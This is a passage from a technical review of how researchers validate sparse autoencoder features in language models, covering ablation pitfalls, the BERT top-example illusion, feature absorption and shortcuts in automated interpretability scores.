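Testing on new prompts, a standard defence against flukes, isn't enough to rule out this illusion. It persisted when the researchers measured these effects on prompts they hadn't used in training, though they suspect it is strongest when a direction has been fitted to a small dataset. Patching the whole component is a better check.

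Sparse autoencoder features are probably less exposed to this problem, because training doesn't select their directions by how they affect the output. They become more exposed if someone tries thousands of features and reports the one that steers best. Clamping a feature to an extreme value is also risky, because a dormant direction is one that has little effect at normal values but can have a large effect outside them.

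### Compensation and unexplained error

Ablation can also make a feature look less important than it is. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and when it is removed, a later layer responds by adding an extra 1.5. The score then drops by only 0.5. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. It can't happen in Bricken and colleagues' model, which has only one layer, but it could in any deeper one. Running the ablation twice, once with later layers held at their original values and once with them free to change, would separate the feature's direct effect from the later layers' response.

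Several features may also share a role from the start. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features in an image classifier, first only where each fired most strongly and then across the whole image. The effects were slight, and the paper concludes that the features are "not individually decisive causal units". The features may not matter, or each may share its role with others. Suppressing them as a group would help distinguish these explanations.

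The autoencoder's error causes a similar difficulty. When Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature, they change only the reconstruction and add the unexplained remainder back as it was, so that a poor reconstruction doesn't damage the model. But their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the activations' variance, which could leave up to 35% in the remainder. If part of a concept lies there, ablating its feature leaves that part in place. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites evidence that the original activations predict substantial parts of the remainder, so it is not just noise. A null result from ablation is therefore weaker evidence than a clear effect.

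### Matched controls and repeated tests

A clear effect from removing a feature still needs a comparison, because removing almost anything large from a layer can disturb the output. Randomly chosen features make a poor control because most are inactive on any given token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses a stricter control for features tied to one token, such as the "al" in "et al." It compares each feature with five others from the same dictionary that have similar activations at the same positions.

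Across two families of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the single-token features did more damage. They scored 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means they always did more damage. Among the weakest quarter of activations, they still scored 0.27 to 0.43, so the size of the edit can't explain the whole effect.

Steering a feature may also change many things besides its supposed target. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* checks for this in a toy model by comparing the change in the target with the average change in everything else. The paper's first steering code had a bug that made it steer away from some concepts, because it always pushed in the positive direction even when the learned direction pointed exactly away from the true feature. A similarity score that ignores the sign can't detect this reversal.

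Effects can also vary between prompts. Hoang argues that a feature can contribute coherently to the output without promoting the same tokens every time, so researchers should repeat an intervention across contexts and check how consistent the effects are. Testing new prompts helps with this problem but can't rule out a dormant pathway.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* applies the same idea to the dictionary, in an image model. It ablates a feature, then ablates the matching feature in a second autoencoder trained on the same layer from a different random seed, and compares the two changes in the output. Since the second autoencoder may have split the feature into several, the paper also tries ablating a group of up to eight features in place of the single match. If neither the match nor any group reproduces the original change, the effect may depend on how the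 first autoencoder happened to divide up the layer.

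## Do the strongest activations represent the rest?

Most labels start from a feature's top-activating examples, and people who study single inputs or run interventions usually rely on those labels too. But top examples are an unusual sample because they are the strongest activations in one collection of text. The list may look different for another collection. The feature's weaker activations may be about something else, and it may not activate on texts that look just like its top examples.

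### The BERT illusion

This worry predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's final layer, one per neuron. For a given neuron and collection, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values.

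In the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked what songs mean. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each list looks coherent but suggests a different label for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed lists of ten sentences to pairs of annotators. The annotators knew which collection a list came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random draw.

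| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The random directions are the most worrying part of the result, because if their top examples look as meaningful as a neuron's, a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is not evidence that the neuron represents anything.

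Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the collections, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction come from a different region in each collection. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten farthest often share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. A few unusual sentences also recur among the top examples. In the Quora collection, the 1% of questions most distant from the others supplied 48% of all top examples, though the illusion persisted without them. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another found 40 patterns in 25 lists.

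The study also found directions that do seem to mean something. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, it happened in all four collections, which would almost never occur by chance. Lists of ten sentences could not reveal these regularities, which appeared when the researchers compared the full range of activations across collections.

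The 80% figure doesn't apply to sparse autoencoder features. A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so it has a top ten even in a collection that contains nothing relevant. A sparse feature is zero on most tokens and may not fire at all in such a collection. But its top examples still depend on the corpus. The remedy in both cases is to collect top examples separately from several kinds of text, including the kind on which the model will be used, and to print their activations alongside. In BERT, the activation ranges of the top tens from two collections overlapped only 38% of the time, so many of the lists showed activations that would have been unremarkable in another collection.

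### Why weak activations fit the label less well

Even within one corpus, top examples cover only the strong end of a feature's range. Bricken and colleagues had features rated separately for each activation interval, and the interpretations fit the weaker intervals less well. Their Arabic feature, for example, fires strongly almost only on Arabic text, but its weakest activations are mostly on other text.

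A feature may fire weakly on unrelated concepts because the direction its encoder reads, $e$, is slightly wrong. Suppose the feature's activation is $e^{\top}x - 1$ whenever that is positive. Its own concept adds 10 units to $x$ along a direction whose cosine similarity with $e$ is 0.95, and an unrelated concept adds 10 units along a direction whose similarity is 0.15. The feature then fires at 8.5 on its own concept and at 0.5 on the unrelated one, so its strong activations come only from its own concept.

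The weak firings could also be harmless noise. Under superposition, the directions for different concepts aren't quite at right angles, so even a feature perfectly aligned with one concept responds slightly to others. If this interference doesn't disrupt the language model's own computation, later layers may not depend on these firings.

Or the feature may really be polysemantic, with one meaning when it fires strongly and another when it fires weakly. The label would then be incomplete, and it would be wrong about most firings if most are weak.

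These explanations make different predictions about weak firings. If the firings are noise, the inputs that cause them should have no common theme, and ablating the firings should have no consistent effect on the output. If they carry a second meaning, the inputs should share a theme, and ablation should have a distinct effect. If the feature's direction is poorly aligned, the weak firings should occur on a few related concepts, and retraining the autoencoder should change which ones.

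The little evidence so far is mixed. The matching Arabic feature in the second copy of the language model was, if anything, more specific at weak activations. That suggests the first feature's off-label firings are accidental, although the two language models may also have different interference. But ablating single-token features in Gemma-2-2B had an effect even at weak activations, so some weak firings matter, at least for features of that kind.

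A random sample of a feature's firings can be used to estimate what share of them don't fit its label. If 50 randomly chosen firings all fit, that share is probably below 6%. The 50 strongest firings can't support this estimate because they aren't a random sample.

### Whether weak activations matter

People who discount weak activations argue, as Bricken and colleagues do, that strong activations have larger effects. This is a good argument for a single firing, because a firing at 0.5 moves the activation vector only a sixteenth as far as a firing at 8.

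Many features can fire weakly on the same token. Suppose 10 features fire at 8 and 250 fire at 0.5. If their directions are unrelated, the weak contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 8 ($0.5\sqrt{250}$), compared with about 25 for the strong ones. But if each weak feature has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with some shared direction, together they add 12.5 along it, more than any single strong feature contributes. A concept such as deception could then be present mainly in the weak activations of many features whose labels don't mention it.

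Templeton and colleagues' code error feature is some evidence against this possibility, because changing that feature alone made the model ignore a bug. But they clamped it to a large negative value, which might also have cancelled the contributions of other features.

Weak activations also make it harder to trace a computation through several layers. A later feature might respond to a combination of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and one for praise. We would understand the later feature's response when the bridge feature fires strongly, but not when the bridge feature fires weakly for unknown reasons.

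One compromise is to ignore activations below half of the feature's maximum. For the invented feature above, with 900 weak firings and 100 strong ones, this cut-off raises specificity from 37% to 100% but discards 270 of the 370 correct firings. That loss may be acceptable for a quick view of what the model represents strongly on a text, but the cut-off would be a bad way to check whether a concept is present at all.

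### Testing whether a feature fires on similar texts

A feature's misses never appear among its activating examples, and reading random text where the feature is inactive turns up few of them. With the invented counts from the start, a reader would go through about 770 inactive tokens for every miss.

Researchers therefore need texts that are likely to contain the concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a preliminary test that filters an existing dataset for such texts. Such tests usually rely on a label, so if the feature doesn't activate on a selected text, the problem might be the label rather than the feature.

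Tian and colleagues avoided labels altogether. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect 15 snippets on which the feature fires, from two million tokens of text. Ten are the strongest firings, and the other five are a sample that favours stronger ones.
2. Show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that keep whatever the snippets have in common and vary in the same ways.
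3. Run ten new texts through the language model. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of them on which it fires.

Adding labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The method was applied to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated interpretability score. A feature could therefore score well on interpretability and still have poor sensitivity, as 82 did. Chance probably explains some of these cases, because a feature that fires on 70% of similar texts has about a 15% chance of scoring 50% or less when tested on only ten. It would almost never score 20% or less, so the 23 features that did are more convincing cases of poor sensitivity.

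To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, people compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the real examples and only one "unrelated". They also rated 83% of the texts that did activate the feature "indistinguishable". This is good evidence that the failed texts were mostly good imitations, although the sample is small and one of the paper's authors helped with the ratings.

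A text can look right to a person but lack something the feature needs to activate. In about 30% of the new texts, the word that should have activated the feature had five or fewer tokens before it, and features failed to activate more often in these texts. Eight features with good scores did not activate on any of their new texts, and the lack of context may be the reason for three of them.

### Wider dictionaries and rewording

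Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Across 29 dictionaries from *Gemma Scope*, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the rate of misses roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in all seven types of sparse autoencoder they compared, on two language models, even after adjusting for how often features fire.

These averages cover only features that fired at least 15 times in the two million tokens and still fired on shortened versions of their examples. These two rules excluded 51% of the features sampled at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. Stricter and looser versions of the second rule gave the same trend, but nobody knows how the rarest features would do.

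*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) gives a different explanation for lost sensitivity. Huang, Jiang and colleagues paraphrased texts and checked whether features active on the original stayed active. In their TopK autoencoders, they varied the number of features kept, $k$, separately from dictionary size. The table gives average sensitivity for the features they call rare.

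| What varied | Lowest setting | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept: 32, 64 or 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Keeping more features improved the reconstruction but made the rare features less reliable, while dictionary size had little effect. Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries and higher in those with more active features.

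The studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The 2026 study uses much smaller dictionaries, and its "rare" features fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, which would make them unusually common in most of the dictionaries discussed so far. It also measures sensitivity on the average of a text's activation vectors, although the autoencoders learned to reconstruct the vectors of single tokens. In a further comparison on Gemma-2-9B, quadrupling the dictionary size with $k$ fixed lowered sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647, which agrees with the earlier study. It isn't yet clear how much of the decline comes from dictionary size.

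Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how far each active feature's score was above the cut-off for being kept. Of the firings closest to the cut-off, 94.1% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One feature fell from 128th, the last place kept, to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content. So a feature's top examples also make it look more dependable than it is, because strong firings are the most likely to survive a change of wording.

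Some of the lost firings may not be errors, because a feature that responds to a particular word or sentence structure should stop firing when a paraphrase removes it. The researchers acknowledge that some rare features may work this way.

### Feature absorption

Some misses have a known cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letters of words. A word's first letter is convenient to study because anyone can check it. They also trained a probe to detect each letter from the model's activations, which showed whether the activations contained the information a feature would need to detect it.

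Feature 6510 in a dictionary for layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", even though the probe can classify that word and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires on it instead.

Feature 1085 carries the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. When the researchers ablated each active feature on "short" and measured the model's preference for the correct first letter, feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption because the narrower feature has absorbed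 part of the broader one.

Absorption follows from the training loss. Suppose the language model adds a direction $p$ for words that start with S and a direction $c$ for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. On "short", the autoencoder has to rebuild $p + c$:

- With one feature for each direction, both have an activation of 1, and the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.
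- If the "short" feature has the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, it can rebuild the vector alone with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

Both solutions reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the loss favours the second. The S feature must then be inactive on "short". Its encoder can achieve this by computing $p - c$, which is 1 on other words that start with S and 0 on "short".

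Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second concept occurred only with the first, the first concept's feature stopped firing whenever the second was present. The same pressure exists wherever one concept implies another, as being a pig implies being a mammal, an example Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) give in *SAEBench*. They also point out that the cases a feature misses tend to be unpredictable, so it might fire on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

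### Why a browser page cannot show the gap

A browser page for feature 6510 can't show this gap, because its examples and histogram cover only tokens where it fires. The page for feature 1085 does show "short", but a reader would naturally label that feature "short", without mentioning first letters. The list of similar features probably wouldn't connect the two, because feature 1085's direction points only slightly towards "starts with S". A visitor could type "short" into the page and see that feature 6510 doesn't fire, but only someone who already suspected that word would try it.

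Finding absorption requires a list of cases chosen independently of the feature. For first letters, researchers can go through the model's vocabulary, find the words where the S feature does not activate but the probe still detects the S, and check which other feature carries that information. Something similar may explain why the Arabic feature misses "al-". No such list exists for a concept like deception, so a monitoring tool that relied on one feature could miss whole categories of cases without any warning on the feature's page.

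Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had trained. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. They think their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates.

Comparisons between types of autoencoder also need care. Karvonen and colleagues first reported low absorption in ordinary ReLU autoencoders. After they improved the training method, ReLU autoencoders had the highest absorption, and they now think that many dead features had hidden the problem. Matryoshka autoencoders had the least. They train nested dictionaries of increasing size, so the broad features have to reconstruct the input without the narrow ones. Unlike in the other types, absorption didn't generally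 increase with size. Yet Tian and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of Matryoshka features still fell with size, so first-letter absorption can't fully explain that decline.

Synthetic data avoids the need for a detector. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activation vectors from 16,384 known concepts, some of them arranged in hierarchies, and matches each learned feature to the concept it fits best. It can then count every miss and calculate the feature's specificity and sensitivity exactly. This makes it useful for comparing training methods, but it can't be used to find the words that a feature of a real language model misses.

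## Do interpretability scores measure the explanation?

An automated interpretability score depends on the feature, its label, and the examples used to test the label. A feature that fires on unrelated texts will score badly with any label. A feature that fires on a single concept will also score badly if its label is wrong. And if the examples reveal which texts activate the feature, even a useless label can score well. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened. *FADE* (2025) uses four separate metrics to tell these faults apart, and warns that methods relying on one metric, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

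### A rule that never reads the label

In fuzzing, a language model (the scorer) judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit a label. In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well a simple rule could do on such tests without reading the label or the text.

Chen took 500 random features from a dictionary for GPT-2 Small and 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for them. A typical run has 20 activating examples and five non-activating ones. Neuronpedia cuts the activating examples to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the centre token in 91.3% of them. The program then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, which almost always includes the centre token.

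A non-activating example has no activations to mark, so the program marks random positions. But it resets its random number generator for each example, so the marks land in the same places in every such example of a run, and almost never on the centre.

A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked therefore has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating examples accepted and the share of non-activating examples rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. The language-model scorers, which read both the label and the text, averaged 0.838 (0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B).

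The number of marks is also a giveaway. Non-activating examples have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9, because the program bases the first number on all active tokens, including those too weak to be marked. Chen found similar shortcuts elsewhere:

| Fuzzing examples | What the rule checks | Rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 1,001 runs | Centre token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
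| GPT-2 Small, 1,001 runs | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs | Centre token marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with EleutherAI's current code | One fixed position unmarked | 0.978 | not measured |

The Gemma runs use longer texts in which the peak can fall anywhere, which removes the centre shortcut but leaves the other shortcut. EleutherAI's code also uses the same random seed to draw the examples for writing and testing a label, so the labelling model has already seen 10 of every 50 test examples.

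### The most that marks can give away

Let $S$ be whatever a rule reads from the marks, such as whether the centre is marked. Let $p_+(S)$ and $p_-(S)$ be how often each value of $S$ occurs in activating and non-activating examples, and let $g(S)$ be the probability that the rule answers "yes". The rule accepts a share $\sum g\,p_+$ of the activating examples and rejects a share $1 - \sum g\,p_-$ of the others, so its balanced accuracy is

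$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sum_S g(S)\,\big[p_+(S) - p_-(S)\big]\Big)$$

The sum is largest if the rule answers "yes" exactly where $p_+$ is greater than $p_-$. That maximum is called the total variation distance, $\text{TV}$, between the two distributions, which gives

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre is marked in 91% of activating examples and 5% of non-activating ones. The centre rule accepts 91% of the first group and rejects 95% of the second, so it scores (0.91 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.93. The distance is 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.86, and the bound is also 0.93, so no rule that uses only the centre mark can do better, though one that also counted the marks might.

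If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, the distance is zero and every rule that uses only the marks scores 0.5. One way to match the distributions is to give each non-activating example the mark positions of a randomly chosen activating example of the same length. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it.

### Whether the scorers use the shortcut

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version produced the runs. A wrong inference would affect only the positions of the marks in non-activating examples. If those positions were always random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The result for the number of marks is safer because it doesn't depend on the positions.

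Chen also checked whether the scorers used the centre rule, by looking in the first 50 features for examples where it gives the wrong answer. There were only 16 for each of three scorers. In 11 of these, the feature was active but the centre was unmarked, and the scorers correctly accepted nine or ten. In the other five, the centre was marked but the feature was inactive, and the scorers correctly rejected all five. These results show no sign that the scorers followed the centre mark, though 16 examples are very few. The scorers may have used the number of marks, since they did somewhat better on features where counting marks worked well.

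Chen also checked whether the centred examples change which features score best, using simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, as the scorer. For 49 features, Jev's average score was 0.478 on the stored examples and 0.331 on new ones whose peaks could be anywhere. The new examples were also longer and included a larger share of random text, so the drop isn't all due to the shortcut. The two feature rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and a test Chen had specified in advance didn't show that the shortcut had reordered them. The test used only one scorer and 49 features, so it could have missed a modest change.

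Shuffling the labels tests more directly whether a scorer uses them. When Chen gave Jev the wrong labels on the new examples, its score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and a small open Llama model's score fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The wrong labels would have made little difference if these models had been relying on where the peak usually is.

Models trained on the stored examples are a greater worry. Chen trained a small scorer on them twice, once with labels and once without, and the version without labels still reached 83% of the other's score. When Chen tested the version trained with labels on the new examples, its score fell by 63%.

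This makes the absolute value of a stored fuzzing score weak evidence for a label, but it doesn't show that the published rankings are wrong. A score is more convincing when reported with two others from the same examples: the best score a rule can get while ignoring the label, and the scorer's result with shuffled labels.

### Finding the right text or the right word

A simulation score pools tokens from several texts, so a scorer can do well by predicting which texts activate the feature, even if it can't tell which words do. Chen separates these two abilities. If $r$ is the correlation between predicted and true activations over all tokens, then

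$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's mean, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' means, with each text weighted by its length. $B$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. The first term is what picking the right words contributes, and the second is what picking the right texts contributes.

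The invented feature for "the" in writing about machine learning shows the difference. It was active on two words in one snippet and inactive in a snippet about a dog. The split uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, so the totals differ slightly from the earlier ones, which used rank correlation.

| Label (invented example) | Within texts | Between texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" in writing about machine learning | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
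| the word "the" | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| writing about machine learning | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The last label leads to the same prediction for every word in a snippet, so its whole score comes from choosing the right snippet. No predictor of this kind can score above $\sqrt{B}$, which is 0.35 here.

OpenAI's original simulation data mix each neuron's strongest texts with random ones. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted the true mean activation of each text for all its tokens and got an average correlation of 0.288. GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160. Those means aren't available as a shortcut, because calculating them requires the true activations. But the files list the five strongest texts first, and predicting 1 for those texts and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. GPT-4 wasn't given that order, so its score can't have come from using it.

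The split can also change how to read a comparison between scorers. Jev beat GPT-4 on these neurons by 0.037, but 0.027 of that lead came from picking the right texts. On Chen's new examples, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from picking the right words within a text.

### Scores that change when someone repeats the test

Even without shortcuts, a score depends on which examples the test happens to include. To measure this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, two open models, while changing one setting at a time. They then calculated a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

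$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

At 1, each feature gets the same score every time. Around 0, a feature's score in one run is no guide to its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus:

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
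|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a label barely changed the simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples changed them a great deal. This change was not visible in averages such as Pythia's mean detection score, which stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. However, for simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

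The type of sparse autoencoder affected scores much less than these settings did. For simulation on Pythia, it accounted for less than 7% of the variance, while which examples were sampled accounted for 59%. If two papers use different examples and report slightly different scores for two types of autoencoder, the autoencoders may not be the cause of the gap.

Some of this instability could reflect real differences between datasets, since a feature for code should score differently on GitHub and on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, another general collection of text. The coefficient also falls if the sampled features are about equally interpretable, because there are few stable differences to detect.

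Larger tests can make scores more reliable. If errors in different draws are independent, averaging $k$ draws raises a reliability of $\rho$ to $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. Ten draws would raise the reliability of detection scores on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.68, but would not help simulation scores, whose estimated reliability is below zero.

It's unclear how general the near-zero results are. When Chen split the examples for the 49 GPT-2 features in half, the repeatability of Jev's rankings was about 0.9, but that test used a different model and scorer and kept the labels fixed. When Chen compared competing labels for the same feature, the best label differed between halves for 25% to 31% of features. That is a fairly high rate, since most features had only two labels. Ten examples can therefore be too few to choose between labels even when they are enough to rank features.

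Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating a test with new random draws before interpreting its scores. Comparing the labels isn't enough, because they stayed similar even when the scores changed. Better examples also help. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses examples from separate articles for writing labels and for testing them. It also adds up to 50 harder non-activating examples per feature, in which another feature with a similar direction fires. In addition, two language models test each other's labels.

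### Tests that leave out the label

A low score can mean either a bad label or a bad feature. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by testing the feature without a label. It counts a feature as interpretable if a person who sees some of its activating examples can tell other activating examples from non-activating ones, even if nobody can describe the pattern.

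Their main test is intruder detection. A person or language model sees five short texts and tries to pick out the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83 and were usually a little lower, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. Accuracy fell on weaker activations but stayed well above 20%, so weaker activations still carry some information.

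In a variation, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four were among the strongest activations and one was among the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. If most features had a single meaning that was either present or absent, strong and weak examples should look alike, and the model should do no better than guessing.

A second test, which takes less compute, uses a small model that turns texts into vectors. It checks whether a new activating example lies closer to other activating examples than to non-activating ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human results, which rose to 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned the small model on features with good fuzzing and detection scores. The fine-tuned test therefore depends on labels indirectly, because fuzzing and detection use them.

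Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder detection, while detection scores had a correlation of only 0.48. Van der Ben and colleagues, however, called detection the most stable method and fuzzing unreliable. These findings are compatible because a stable score doesn't necessarily match human judgment. A noisy score can also match it when there are enough examples, and Paulo and Belrose gave the language models 100 prompts per feature. Fuzzing may also match intruder detection better partly because both mark tokens, which detection doesn't do.

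Intruder detection avoids errors in the label, but it still depends on the examples. The marks in the intruder are at random positions, which might reveal that it is the intruder in some cases. Chen didn't test this task. Like any test built on activating examples, it also can't detect a feature's misses.

### Labels that survive experiments

If the label is the problem, one remedy is to write a better one. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model agents to do roughly what Templeton and colleagues did by hand for the code error feature. The agents propose several labels from a feature's top examples, write new texts to test each one, and run the texts through the model to see whether the feature fires. They then accept, reject or revise each label. If several labels survive, the final description can include more than one pattern.

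Neuronpedia's method labeled one Qwen3-4B feature "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agents tried "won't" and "don't", found that the feature didn't fire, and narrowed the label to "can't". They also confirmed that a feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on code for locking a shared resource but not on "He turned the lock on the door".

Han and colleagues compared the labels with Neuronpedia's in two ways. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the label alone, that activate the feature at least half as strongly as its top example. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score. Averaged over 12 layers in three models, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. They used GPT-5 for both methods, so a stronger language model doesn't explain the gain. The sample was small, with ten features per layer.

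The larger gain is in generative accuracy, the measure closest to what the agents practise, which is writing text that activates the feature. This measure also favours narrow labels. If a feature fires on both "can't" and "cannot", the label "can't" could still score 100%. The modest gain in predictive accuracy is therefore a useful check, though simulation has its own problems. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses a measure that combines how much of a feature's activity the label covers with how well it excludes other text. On 100 features, the paper's agent scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%.

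Generative accuracy doesn't use marked or non-activating examples, so the fuzzing shortcuts can't affect it. But these experiments can improve only the label, and even the best label will describe a feature badly if the feature has no coherent pattern.

### Features that look clean only in isolation

A feature can also have an accurate label and still be misleading. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people find out whether a fault lies in the feature or its label. They tried it with three interpretability researchers on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had written labels for each feature, and each label had three automated scores.

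One feature fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and seemed to represent words starting with "sta". A second fired on "state", and its label, "references to 'state'", was accurate. Each feature looked sensible on its own. One of the researchers noticed only by comparing them that the first seemed to cover every word starting with "sta" except "state". Better labels or cleaner scoring examples couldn't reveal that gap, because the fault is in how the dictionary divides the words between the two features.

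The three researchers found few such pairs. A much more common problem was features with no coherent pattern, which made up 43% to 46% of the dictionary in their final results. If that's right, most of the failures came from the features, so better labels wouldn't fix them. But the percentages are rough, because each researcher categorized only about 100 features by hand and a classifier extended their judgments to the other 16,000 or so. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had categorized with a language model's help. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29.

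On the same 233 features, the automated scores were especially bad at spotting incoherent ones. A method that used only the scores and the similarity of directions identified 10% of the incoherent features and passed 58% of them as well explained. The researchers, with the classifier's help, identified 67% to 87%. However, the cut-off for passing was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing gives on each of the three scores, so a stricter cut-off might have rejected more incoherent features.

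Kim and colleagues probably missed some of the divided concepts too. By default, their tool suggests a pair for comparison only if the two directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. Pairs like the "short" and S features that Chanin and colleagues found would probably fall below that threshold.

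## Do good scores show that the model learned the feature?

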